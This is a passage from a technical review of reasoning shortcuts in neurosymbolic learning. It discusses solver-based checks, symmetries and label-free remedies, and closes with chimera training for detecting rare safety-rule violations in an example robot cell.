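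For such rules, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. A short argument shows why. Let R be the share of inputs that the network misreads, L the share of wrong labels and c the number of possible values. There are c(c − 1) ways to mistake one value for another, so at least one of them, say reading a 3 as a 4, affects a share of at least R / (c(c − 1)) of the inputs. If the k inputs are independent draws, all k show this same mistake with at least that probability raised to the power k, and the label is then wrong. Therefore

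R ≤ c(c − 1) × L^(1/k).

For two digits, a label error of one in a million limits the concept error to 90 × 0.001 = 9%. A label error of 1% gives a limit above 100%, which is no guarantee. The argument also requires the data to include repeated values, such as two 3s. It does not cover the robot cell, where the two inputs are of different kinds.

### Counting with a solver

The benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) includes a tool, countrss, that turns the counting formula into a problem for existing solvers. The builder supplies the rules as a logical formula and lists the combinations in the coverage. The tool represents each possible reading with yes-or-no unknowns. For XOR with joint processing, four combinations of two digits each require eight unknowns, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible remappings. The tool then adds a condition for each covered combination, requiring its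 reading to lead to the correct label. A model counter, which is a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula, finds that 16 of the 256 remappings meet all four conditions.

Larger tasks have too many solutions to list, so the counter estimates their number. It usually does this by adding random parity conditions, for example that an even number of some randomly chosen unknowns must be "yes". Each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough remain, the counter counts them and doubles the result once for each condition it added. If 37 solutions remain after ten conditions, the estimate is 37 × 1,024, or about 38,000.

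The list of true combinations can become too long to generate. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* points out that generating it is feasible for a task with 3,125 combinations but not for one with 18 three-valued concepts, which has about 387 million.

### Checking for a single alternative

Often the exact number of shortcuts matters less than whether any exist, and a single example is enough to prove that one does. Akihiro Takemura, Katsumi Inoue and Masaaki Nishino designed the check in *Constraint-Based Analysis* to test for existence. They start from a set of network outputs, each standing for a group of images that the network treats alike, such as all images of a 3. A mapping assigns a value to each output, and it is valid if it satisfies the rules.

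In their main example, the digits run from 0 to 3, and the training data contain only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. If the network must give each digit a different value, it can give the 0 any of four values, which determines the value of the 3, and it can give the 1 either of the two remaining values. This makes eight valid mappings, seven of which are shortcuts.

A quick test is to swap two values throughout a valid mapping and see whether the rules still hold. Swapping 1 and 2 leaves both sums correct here, which reveals a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues proved that if a rule set has no shortcuts, every such swap breaks at least one rule. For ten digits, the test tries only 45 swaps on the intended mapping, whereas there are 3,628,800 one-to-one mappings.

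A rule set can pass the test and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs have the intended values 0, 1 and 2, and each value must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three forward by one or two steps gives 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1, and both satisfy the rules.

The full check therefore searches all mappings using answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds every assignment that meets a list of conditions. The builder declares the outputs and values and writes each rule as a combination to exclude. The program first confirms that the intended mapping is valid, then excludes it and runs the solver again to find another valid mapping. If the solver finds none, the rule set has no shortcuts among the mappings searched.

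When the solver finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks an output on which the shortcut differs from the intended mapping, fixes that output to its intended value and runs the check again. In the example with eight mappings, the solver might return the one that swaps 1 and 2. Fixing the output for 1 also determines the output for 2 and leaves two mappings. (The paper's introduction gives four, but the worked example in its extended version gives two.) Fixing the output for 0 then removes the last shortcut. In practice, each repair step requires concept labels, because fixing an output means specifying what a group of images shows.

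These problems are hard in the worst case. Deciding whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative mapping proves that shortcuts exist, and anyone can verify it quickly, but no known method gives a short proof of their absence for every rule set. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest repair from a given list of options is NP-hard.

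The solver still ran quickly on eight benchmark tasks, taking between 0.29 and 0.53 seconds per task and stopping after 10,000 mappings. Four of the tasks use handwritten digits, two use driving scenes and two use simple geometric objects.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only | Outputs fixed by repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
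| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the task with 16 digit pairs, trained models got nearly every sum right and nearly every digit wrong. A check that takes a third of a second would have shown beforehand that this could happen.

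The figures for the last four tasks are less informative about real training sets because Takemura and colleagues represented each task with between two and eight artificial examples and reduced the number of concepts in Kandinsky. Adding examples can remove shortcuts but never create them, so if a small sample has no shortcuts, the full dataset has none either. A count of 10,000 on a small sample may fall when the remaining examples are added.

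The repair procedure succeeded on six of eight tasks, but this result is also less encouraging than it looks. In BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the procedure fixed every output, which amounts to specifying all the concepts by hand. The two failures are hard to explain. Each step fixes an output that was still free, so the procedure as published should finish CLE4EVR within eight steps and SDD-OIA within 21, but the paper reports that it had finished neither after 100.

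### What symmetries add

Takemura and colleagues trace many shortcuts to symmetries, which are relabellings of the values that turn every valid mapping into another valid one. Symmetries help predict how many outputs need fixing. In the example with three rotating values, a symmetry connects all the valid mappings, so fixing one output is enough. In the example with four digits, no rule connects the 0 and the 3 with the 1 and the 2, so each pair needs its own fix.

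Their definition applies the same relabelling to every output, so it requires all outputs to take values from the same set. Xu showed that this isn't true of the four tasks in the lower half of the table. In CLE4EVR, for instance, each of two objects has a colour, a shape, a material and a size, and "red" and "metal" are not alternatives. A builder could make the definition apply by numbering the values of each concept and padding the shorter lists, but the result is misleading.

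Xu tried this on the rule that the two objects must match in colour, shape and material. Twelve combinations satisfy the rule, giving 66 pairs. With padding, symmetries connected only six of the pairs and left 90.91% unexplained. The only relabelling found this way simultaneously swapped red with blue, rubber with metal and one shape with another, and the order of the shapes in a configuration file decided which shape stayed unchanged. When each concept had its own relabelling, symmetries connected all 66 pairs. Xu doesn't dispute the published numbers of shortcuts, but corrects how to group and interpret them.

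The same analysis showed that one of BDD-OIA's 21 concepts, "road clear", follows from four of the others, so only 20 are independent. Another concept, "follow", never changes the permitted actions, so every label fits at least two concept combinations.

Symmetries don't account for every shortcut. The robot cell has no symmetries, because inverting the arm, the guard or both turns at least one normal combination into a violation. Yet most of the remappings that fit its normal data miss the violation. For yes-or-no concepts, Xu proved that symmetries connect all the combinations with a given label only if parity conditions alone can describe that set. The number of combinations in such a set is always a power of two, so symmetries can't connect all three of the robot cell's normal combinations.

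To compare the theory with trained models, Xu also trained ten models to add two digits and ten to multiply them, using only the results as labels, then tested each on 2,000 new pairs. The multiplication models misread a digit but still got the product right 94 times, always when the product was 0. The addition models never made such an error. When one digit is 0, the other has no effect on the product, so once a model identifies the 0 with confidence, training does little to correct its reading of the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all 33 errors of this kind involved 7.

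These were occasional misreadings by models that were right about 97% of the time, so they are not shortcuts in the strict sense, which requires a consistently wrong assignment of meanings. Random errors would account for most of them. Xu calculated from each model's ordinary error rates that chance would produce 6.2 such cases per model, compared with the 9.4 observed. Twelve other results were also ambiguous under the symmetry analysis for a shared network, but the models made no such errors on them. Xu concludes that symmetries show where errors could occur but do not predict where they will.

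The mechanism matters for rare violations because a closed guard in the robot cell acts like the 0 in multiplication. If the extractor assigns probability 1 to the guard being closed, the label is "normal" whether or not the arm is moving, so the model learns nothing about the arm from that image.

### When the model also learns the rules

Everything so far assumes that somebody has written the rules down. Some models learn the rules from data too, including many concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and derive the label from them. A wrong reading of the concepts can then survive because the model learns a wrong rule that compensates for it. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) call such a pair of errors a joint reasoning shortcut.

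In the XOR task with joint processing, 16 remappings fit the fixed rule. If the model may also choose any function from its two concepts to the label, 168 combinations of remapping and rule fit. Eight of these only swap or invert the two concepts and adjust the rule to match. They are harmless because someone who inspects the model could rename the concepts afterwards. The other 160 are joint shortcuts. In one of them, the first concept already encodes the answer, "same" or "different", the second is always 0, and the learned rule copies the first.

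According to Takemura and colleagues, Bortolotti and colleagues showed that eliminating the deterministic joint shortcuts also eliminates all the others, provided extremality holds. Eliminating the deterministic ones is hard when the data contain no violations. In the robot cell, the learned rule could then be "always normal", and all 256 possible joint remappings of the four combinations would fit the data.

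### What a check can tell a builder without violations

If every training example is normal and the rules are fixed, a builder doesn't need a solver to check for shortcuts. As long as the rules permit at least one combination of concepts and the network can give a constant output, it can fit the data by predicting one permitted combination for every input, which classifies every input as normal. Without concept labels or some other restriction, such a task therefore always fails a correct check.

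A check that does pass the rule set has probably made an assumption that excludes the dangerous cases, such as requiring mappings to be one-to-one. If a joint network must read the three normal combinations of the robot cell as three different normal combinations, only "violation" is left for the fourth, and all six remaining remappings raise the alarm. With separate processing, only the intended remapping remains. But ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from reading every guard as closed, which is not a one-to-one mapping. MNIST-Half likewise has no shortcuts among the one-to-one mappings but two among the rest. A builder should rely on the one-to-one requirement only if the model enforces it.

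The count can also be misleadingly low if it includes only readings of the covered combinations. For the robot cell with joint processing, this gives 27 readings instead of 108, and none of the 27 describes what the model does with a violation. The builder therefore has to include the missing combination in the search explicitly.

A solver is useful for comparing remedies before paying for any labels. The builder can use it to check whether any fitting remapping maps a particular violation to a normal combination, rather than whether any shortcut exists at all. Suppose the plan is to collect concept labels for the three normal combinations. With separate processing, the solver finds no such remapping. With a joint network, it finds the three from the robot-cell count, so the same labels would not rule out reading the violation as normal.

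The check's result depends on the coverage the builder enters. The images have no concept labels, so someone has to know whether the log contains an open guard, or inspect it to find out. The check also treats all images with the same concept value as alike. If opening the guard casts a shadow on the arm, a network that recognises a moving arm in every normal image may fail to recognise it during a violation, and no analysis of the rules can detect that.

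## Removing shortcuts without labelling concepts

If a rule set fails the check, its builder has to add something that separates the intended reading from the others. Concept labels would do this, but they are expensive, so it makes sense to first try further rules, records the equipment already keeps, the layout of the image, or extra terms in the training loss. None of these is a general solution. In the preprint of their overview, Marconato and colleagues say that finding effective remedies without a significant annotation cost is an open problem. The journal version, by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), compares eight remedies that need no concept labels. For three of them (adding rules, smoothing and contrastive learning), it lists no test results on any of its benchmark tasks.

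When two interpretations of the concepts fit the training data equally well, a remedy can distinguish between them only by adding outside information, which may be implicit in a design choice. For a rare violation, that information must also apply to a situation that the training data hardly contain, and several otherwise sensible remedies don't meet this requirement.

### Adding rules

The easiest option is to add another rule. In the driving example, the existing rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. If the training data include scenes with a pedestrian in front of a green light, an extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights will break the new rule in those scenes.

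This needs no labels, but somebody has to see which rule is missing. It can also fail in the three-concept version of the task, where the labels carry no information about green lights. The network can satisfy the new rule by never reporting a green light and still confuse the other two concepts, so the rule only helps if something else fixes the meaning of "green light".

In some tasks, adding another rule about the same concepts does not help. Adding a constraint to digit addition would turn it into a different operation. In the robot cell, any true rule about the arm and the guard must permit the three normal combinations, and the existing rule already treats the fourth as a violation, so another rule about these two concepts alone would exclude nothing more. A useful new rule has to connect them to something else that the builder can observe.

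### Training on a second task

A second task can provide that connection. The model learns both tasks together using the same concepts, which is equivalent to training on one task that combines their rules. A remapping must now get both labels right, so adding the task can reduce the number of shortcuts but never increase it. This method requires a second set of labels.

How much the count falls depends on the task. In the two-example addition problem from the first section, where 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, 60 readings fit the sums. Adding a label for whether the first digit is greater than the second leaves 15. One of them reads the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1, which gets both sums and both comparisons right. Adding the product instead leaves four readings, because swapping the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and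 colleagues state that sum and product together leave only the intended reading, but this is not true for these two examples.

Adding a third example that pairs the 4 with the 3 widens coverage enough to leave only the intended reading, provided the model is also trained on either of the second labels. With sums alone, six readings remain. For a network that processes both images jointly, the comparison has an advantage over the product because it reveals the order of the digits.

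In a factory, the second label may already exist. The robot's controller logs the power its motors draw, which shows whether the arm was moving when the camera took each image. The second rule is that this label equals M. With separate processing and no violations in the data, eight remappings fitted the original labels. Adding the second label rules out every remapping that gets the arm's state wrong, which leaves only the intended remapping and the one that always maps the guard to closed.

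The remaining shortcut hides the violation because it classifies a moving arm behind an open guard as a moving arm behind a closed one. More power data cannot exclude it. In normal images of a moving arm, the guard is closed and the network classifies it as closed. When the arm is still, both labels are correct whatever the network predicts about the guard.

The builder lacks a normal event that requires an open guard. Suppose workers load parts by hand through the open guard and scan each part as they load it. The scans provide a label for loading, with the rule that the guard is open during loading. Like the earlier counts for the robot cell, the following counts are this reference's own, and they use the same assumptions.

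| Extra labels on normal images | Joint processing: remappings that fit | of which miss the violation | Separate processing: remappings that fit | of which miss the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 81 | 8 | 7 |
| Power log | 16 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Loading scans | 36 | 27 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

With separate processing, the two records together rule out every remapping except the intended one, although nobody has labelled a concept or recorded a violation. The guard network learns what an open guard looks like from loading, and so recognises one when the arm moves. With joint processing, three quarters of the remappings miss the violation in every row, because the extra labels constrain how the network classifies normal scenes but not the combination that never occurred.

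Such records also contain errors. If the clocks of the camera and the controller differ by a second, images taken just after the arm starts or stops get the wrong label. If the guard has a position switch, its log would give the value of the guard concept directly, and the camera might be unnecessary.

The same approach can separate two violations that trigger the same alarm. If inspectors record which rule somebody broke as well as whether an alarm was due, an extractor that reports a person inside the cell as an open guard will get a label wrong. This doesn't help with violations that are absent from the recorded data, because there are no examples to label.

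### Processing each part separately

As the table shows, separate processing makes the other remedies much more effective. It restricts what the extractor can learn, so it removes remappings before training starts. When an image contains several objects of the same kind, one network can also read all of them, so it needs fewer examples.

Separate processing requires finding the parts first, which is easy in the robot cell. For street scenes, the builder needs either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or a separate object detector, whose mistakes enter the training data. Marconato and colleagues also report that separate processing did not remove all the shortcuts on Kandinsky, a benchmark of simple geometric figures. A network that processes each object separately can still confuse an object's colour with its shape.

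The outside information here is where each concept appears in the image. It is available for rare violations, because the guard is in the same place whether or not anyone is breaking the rule.

### Making the concepts describe the image

Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, trained to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts. If the extractor assigns the same concepts to two different situations, the decoder cannot rebuild both images accurately, and the loss rises. Training therefore favours extractors that assign different concepts to different situations.

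Perfect reconstruction reduces the number of possible readings. Suppose n concept vectors lead to a given label, and all of them occur in the training data. A joint network trained on labels alone may read each of these vectors as any of the n, which allows n^n readings. Perfect reconstruction requires it to read each vector differently, which leaves n! readings. In the task of deciding whether the number of ones among three bits is odd, each label has four vectors, so the count falls from 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576.

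That still leaves 575 shortcuts. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and colleagues tested this with two small networks, one that turned the three bits into concepts and one that turned the concepts back into bits. The input was the bits themselves, so the model didn't have to recognise images. It satisfied the rule and reconstructed its input, but still learned a shortcut.

Reconstruction can't detect a consistent swap of concept names. In the two-example addition problem, it rules out a reading that turns both the 3 and the 5 into a 4, but 36 of the 60 readings remain because they give the four digits four different values.

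The robot cell is a more favourable case if the builder combines reconstruction with separate processing. All seven shortcuts in the earlier table give the same reading for at least two of the normal combinations. The one that always reports a closed guard, for example, does not distinguish a still arm behind an open guard from one behind a closed guard. With separate processing, perfect reconstruction would therefore exclude all seven and leave only the intended remapping, without needing a log or an example of a violation. With a joint network, reconstruction leaves 24 remappings, and 18 of them, again three quarters, miss the violation because the decoder never has to rebuild a scene that is not in the data.

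The favourable result assumes that the image varies only with the concepts. A real image of a guard also varies with the lighting. If the lights are always on when the arm moves, a network could use its "guard closed" output to record whether the lights are on, which might help the decoder more than the position of a thin metal door would. The problem is worse in complex scenes. Marconato and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical for BDD-OIA without additional information such as object outlines, since raw pixels don't separate a pedestrian from the background. The decoder also makes the model larger and harder to train.

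*Towards Overcoming Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning via Efficient Generative Proxies* (Lymperopoulos and Liu, 2026) proposes generative proxies as an efficient way to tackle shortcuts. Efficiency would matter for such a method, but it does not supply missing data. To learn how an open guard looks beside a moving arm, a generative model must either see images of that scene or model the guard and the arm separately.

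Contrastive learning has a similar aim but doesn't use a decoder. The builder makes slightly altered copies of each image, for example by shifting it. Training rewards the extractor for assigning the same concepts to copies of one image and different concepts to different images. This is easier to optimise than reconstruction and also discourages the extractor from assigning the same concepts to different situations, but no theorem guarantees that it reduces the number of shortcuts.

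The alterations must preserve the concepts. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, and cropping the wrong edge of a robot-cell image could remove the guard. The robot cell has only four combinations of concepts, so a batch of 64 images contains many that show the same state. A standard contrastive loss treats these images as different and pushes their concepts apart, although a correct reading would give them the same concepts.

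### Spreading out the predictions

Two lightweight remedies change only the predicted probabilities. One, entropy maximisation, averages the predictions over a batch and rewards the model for spreading that average evenly over the possible concept values. This is meant to stop the model from using only a few of them.

In the robot cell with the power log, the network can learn either the correct guard reading or "always closed". If the guard is open in 30% of the images, the guard concept has an entropy of 0.61 nats under the correct reading and zero under "always closed", so the extra term favours the correct reading. But if the guard is open in only one image in 1,000, the difference is 0.008 nats. The reward is also highest, at 0.69 nats, for an even split, so a network could get a higher reward by reporting "open" for half the images than by reading the guard correctly.

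Spreading the average over all four combinations would be worse, because a quarter of the probability would go to "violation" in data where every label is "normal". This remedy adds the assumption that all concept values are about equally common, which is false for rare violations. Marconato and colleagues report no formal guarantee for entropy maximisation and say it failed to remove the shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

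Smoothing stops the extractor from becoming too confident about any image. The builder can divide the network's raw outputs by a constant, called a temperature, or penalise extreme values. Yang and colleagues showed that this can reduce the risk of a shortcut. Smoothing excludes remappings that assign one concept vector with certainty, but it still allows mixtures of remappings that fit the labels, and these mixtures also predict every label correctly.

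For an alarm rule, smoothing can favour the wrong solution. Suppose the builder limits every output in the robot cell to between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of a violation is p(M) × (1 − p(G)). For an ordinary scene with a moving arm behind a closed guard, the most confident correct prediction gives a violation probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A model that always predicts a still arm and a closed guard gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If all the labels are "normal", this second model has the lower loss, although it never detects a violation. Without the limit, both models could reach zero loss.

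Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction, because smoothing keeps the concepts uncertain while reconstruction makes them carry as much information as possible. Anyone who combines remedies has to check for such conflicts and set a weight for each additional loss term.

### Deriving concept labels from the output labels

Abductive Learning, one of the four families in the first section, replaces predicted concepts that contradict the label with the closest set that agrees with it, then trains the extractor on this set as a pseudo-label. When several sets agree with the label, the definition of "closest" determines which one is used. Yang and colleagues found a lower risk of shortcuts than with other approaches when the distance measure treats all possible explanations as equally close, but the method is not guaranteed to select the true concepts.

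In the robot cell, once the extractor reports a closed guard for every image, no reading contradicts a normal label and each pseudo-label repeats the extractor's output, so the method has no source of information about the violation. Marconato and colleagues report that the method removed all the shortcuts on digit arithmetic but not on BDD-OIA.

### Rules as a matrix

In July 2026, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* proposed changing how the rules enter training. Takemura and Inoue write the rules as a matrix with one row per rule and one column for each basic statement and for its negation. An entry of 1 means that the statement occurs in the rule's conditions. The network supplies a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each statement, and the degree to which all the conditions of a rule hold is

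max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)),

where w₁ to wₙ are the degrees of the n conditions. Two conditions with degrees 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. The system turns each constraint into a rule that derives an extra statement z whenever the constraint fails. Training penalises any value of z above zero, so the error signal goes straight to the network outputs that caused the failure.

Takemura and Inoue's main test is MNIST-Half, where the original training data contain only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Two shortcuts fit these data. One reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. They then added more sums and measured how many digits from 0 to 4 each system recognised, averaging over ten runs. NeurASP, one of the systems they compared, connects a neural network to answer set programming.

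| Method | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 added | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| NeurASP, rule written as arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, permitted pairs listed | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |

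The matrix method did not resolve the original ambiguity. The digits 0 and 1 make up 41% of the test images, so its score of 41.1% suggests that it recognised those two and got nearly all the others wrong. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the meaning of the 2, and the existing sums then determine the meanings of the 3 and the 4. Only the intended reading then fits, whichever method the builder uses.

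The weakest scores in the table cannot come from shortcuts. Any model that reads each digit separately and fits 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 must recognise both 0 and 1, and would score at least 41%. DeepProbLog scored 0.2% and Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1%, so they had evidently not fitted their training data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the matrix method resists shortcuts better.

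The rules also differed between systems. For a sum of 5, the matrix encoding requires the first digit to be a 2 and the second to be a 3, whereas the DeepProbLog program accepts any two digits that add up to 5. Specifying the exact pair comes close to giving a concept label. Changing NeurASP's encoding to list the permitted pairs raised its score from 41.1% to 97.4% when the data included 0 + 2.

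In the experiment with unlabelled sixes, the matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, helped by data in which somebody had already separated the sixes from the other digits. Each training example included an unlabelled image that was always a 6. A builder who had already separated violations in the same way could simply label them. When 9 was the missing digit instead, the method recognised 65.6% of the nines. On USPS, an older collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 42.4% of the sixes and 19.4% of the nines.

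The method's clearer advantage is speed. On 25,600 examples of a task that involves finding the remainder of a sum after division by 9, it trained in about two and a half minutes, while DeepProbLog took 52 minutes. However, it recognised only 63.5% of the digits, compared with 89.5% for DeepProbLog. Takemura and Inoue themselves conclude that linking each output to a single statement is not guaranteed to prevent shortcuts.

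### Background knowledge as a soft preference

Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, add background statements about which concepts normally occur together. An ontology is a formal collection of such statements. A hard constraint would give probability zero to any concept vector that breaks one. Their soft version multiplies the vector's probability by

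exp(−β × total cost of the statements it breaks),

where β sets the strength of the preference. With β and the cost both equal to 1, a vector that breaks one statement keeps 37% of its weight. The model then divides the total weight of the vectors that yield the correct label by the total weight of all vectors, and training maximises the logarithm of this ratio.

The soft version tolerates mistakes in the background knowledge better. A single wrong hard constraint can exclude a situation that really occurs, and the network then cannot learn from that situation. Song and Hoehndorf proved that small errors in the soft penalties change the preferences only by a limited amount. In their experiments, however, a deliberately misleading statement with a large penalty pulled the model towards a shortcut.

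They compared the method with probabilistic predictors, a hard-constraint version and an ensemble method, using ten random starting points. On a six-concept version of BDD-OIA, its concept F1 score was 0.362, compared with 0.330 for the best alternatives and 0.456 for a model with full concept labels. All the models predicted between 76% and 77% of the actions correctly, so action accuracy did not reveal the difference in concept scores. On digit addition, the method's concept score was 0.498, compared with 0.267 for the next best method and 0.991 with full concept labels. When the system used the rules, the background statements and its own predicted sum to choose the digits, its score rose to 0.915.

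Song and Hoehndorf built the digit-addition data so that the smaller digit always came first, and the improvement came from giving the model a prior that favours that order. Without the prior, the concept score dropped from 0.498 to 0.260. They acknowledge that the prior is task-specific. A modest amount of concept supervision raised the score to 0.895 without the prior.

Although training used no concept labels, the researchers used them to select the driving statements. They checked each candidate against the real concept labels and kept it only if fewer than 5% of the cases violated it. In the same check, they found no usable statement for the full set of 21 concepts.

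The preference also does not remove shortcuts from the set of optimal solutions. Once the network assigns all its probability to one concept vector with the correct label, that vector is the only term in both totals, so its penalty cancels out and the loss is zero. The preference therefore influences which solution the model moves towards during training, but has no effect on a model that has already converged to a shortcut.

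Statements about normal operation could help in the robot cell. If the guard is usually open while the arm is still, a preference for that combination favours the correct reading over "always closed". But background knowledge about what usually happens also lowers the probability of unusual events, including the violations the detector is meant to find, so the builder must leave out the safety rule itself. Suppose the extractor gives a real violation a probability of 0.6, and the background knowledge contains "if the arm is moving, the guard is closed", with β and the penalty for breaking this rule both equal to 1. The probability of a violation falls to about 0.36, and an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 no longer sounds.

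### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it changes | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added rules | The rules | None in general | No new rule about arm and guard alone can help |
| Second task | The rules and labels | Can only lower the count | The power log leaves "guard always closed" |
| Separate processing | What the extractor can learn | Lowers the count | Seven of eight remappings still miss the violation |
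| Reconstruction | The training objective | Excludes reading different training situations alike | Consistent exchanges of names survive |
| Contrastive learning | The training objective | None | Altered images can change the concept |
| Entropy maximisation | The training objective | None | Rewards an even split even when one value is rare |
| Smoothing | The training objective or the extractor's outputs | Excludes only fully confident shortcuts | Can favour the all-normal solution |
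| Abductive pseudo-labels | The training targets | None that the concepts are correct | Repeats the extractor's output if all readings are normal |
| Matrix method | How the rules enter training | None | Did not resolve the original MNIST-Half data |
| Soft ontology priors | The training objective | Limits the effect of small errors in the statements | Penalty cancels once the model is certain |

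## Training when violations are absent or very rare

The remedies in the previous section do not determine how a joint network classifies a moving arm behind an open guard, because the training data contain no examples of one. A developer who can't collect violations can try to construct them from normal data. If the data contain a few violations, the developer needs to make sure they affect what the network learns.

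### Building a violation from two normal images

Chimera training, which Ascárate and colleagues released in May 2026 and revised in July, combines the internal features of two normal images without generating any pictures. It requires a known rule and concept labels for the training images.

The developer first uses concept labels to train an ordinary network to recognise the concepts. The developer then keeps this network's features, which are the numbers it computes for an image just before its final predictions.

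Next, a program compiles the rule into a graph. The concepts are at the bottom, and each "and", "or", "if … then" or "if and only if" is a node above the parts it connects. The graph for M → G has two concepts and one operator node. In a longer rule, such as "if the arm is moving, the guard is closed and the cell is empty", the "and" has its own node below the "if … then".

Each operator node has a small neural network. It takes the features of the node's operands, with a flag for any operand that the rule negates. It outputs the probability that the node's part of the rule is true, plus new features for the node above. The concept labels determine exactly whether each part of the rule is true, so every operator network has its own training target. Training starts at the bottom of the graph and freezes each level before moving up.

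Chimera training takes the rule's two operands from different images instead of the same one. Suppose frame A shows a moving arm behind a closed guard, and frame B shows a still arm behind an open guard while a worker loads parts. Both frames are normal. The method uses frame A's features for the arm and frame B's features for the guard. According to the labels, the arm is moving and the guard is open, so the rule is false and the target is "violation". This target is exact because it follows from the two labels and the definition of "if … then". The opposite pairing uses the still arm from B and the closed guard from A, so its target is "normal".

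Random pairing produces many violations. If the arm moves in 40% of the normal frames and the guard is open in 30%, about 12% of the chimeras are violations, although the original data contain none. But pairing can't produce any violations if the guard is closed in every frame.

To score a new image, the trained model puts that image's features in both positions. The violation score is one minus the probability that the rule holds.

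### Results on three datasets

Ascárate and colleagues tested the method on CLEVRER (videos of simulated objects that collide), OpenImages (photographs with labelled objects) and VidOR (home videos with labelled objects and relations). They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal example. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

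| Method | CLEVRER (26 rules) | OpenImages (16 rules) | VidOR (35 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to predicted concepts, assumed independent | 0.750 | 0.821 | 0.490 |
| Operator networks, normal samples only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Single network, normal samples only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Single network with chimeras | 0.829 | 0.893 | 0.708 |
| Operator networks with chimeras | 0.833 | 0.899 | 0.724 |

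The first row is the independent-events baseline, which applies the rule to the predicted probabilities as a probabilistic inference layer does when it assumes independence. The operator networks with chimeras beat it on 23 of the CLEVRER rules, 33 of the VidOR rules and 14 of the 15 OpenImages rules that had a defined score.

The single network predicts the truth of the whole rule without a graph. With chimeras it does nearly as well, and the differences are close to the variation between training runs, which was about 0.01. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that the chimeras account for most of the gain. The graph also shows which part of a rule failed and lets developers reuse trained parts in other rules.

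The scores of 0.500 come from runs in which every training sample satisfied the rule, so the networks had no example of a violation to learn from and the all-normal solution fitted perfectly. Ascárate and colleagues present these runs as controlled ablations, meaning versions of their own model with one component removed, so the scores are not evidence against any competing method. They call one of the ablations a semantic-loss baseline, but it isn't the Semantic Loss from the first section.

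The independent-events baseline is the more useful comparison, and the gain over it depends on how well the concept network works. The gain was largest on VidOR, where the concept network was poor, averaging an AUROC of 0.679 per concept. The operator networks take its features as input instead of its final probabilities, so they can use evidence that those probabilities lose.

When concepts are easy to recognise, the baseline may be enough. It scored 0.9995 without any chimeras on still images of simple objects from CLEVR, the dataset that CLEVRER extends to video. Ascárate and colleagues attribute the baseline's drop to 0.750 on CLEVRER to the independence assumption, because a collision links several concepts at once. However, the CLEVRER concepts were also harder to recognise. The concept network had an AUROC of 0.991 for "blue sphere" but only 0.742 for "a sphere and a cylinder collide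 in the first half of the video". The comparison doesn't show whether the independence assumption or the harder concepts caused the drop. A builder who has concept labels and a clear view of the arm and the guard should therefore try the plain rule first.

Violations were also often common in these tests. One CLEVRER rule requires any collision between a sphere and a cube to happen in the first half of the video and after the objects have entered the scene. Of the 2,056 test videos with a sphere-cube collision, 1,015 broke the rule. One OpenImages rule is "if there is a tree, there is a palm tree". In the validation set, 3,611 images have a tree and 122 have a palm tree, so about 97% of the images with trees break the rule. Such rules can test whether a model learns to evaluate a rule, but they are very different from a safety rule that people seldom break.

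A model can reach an AUROC of 0.8 without evaluating the whole rule. If the arm moves in 40% of normal images, a detector that flags every moving arm, regardless of the guard, scores exactly 0.8.

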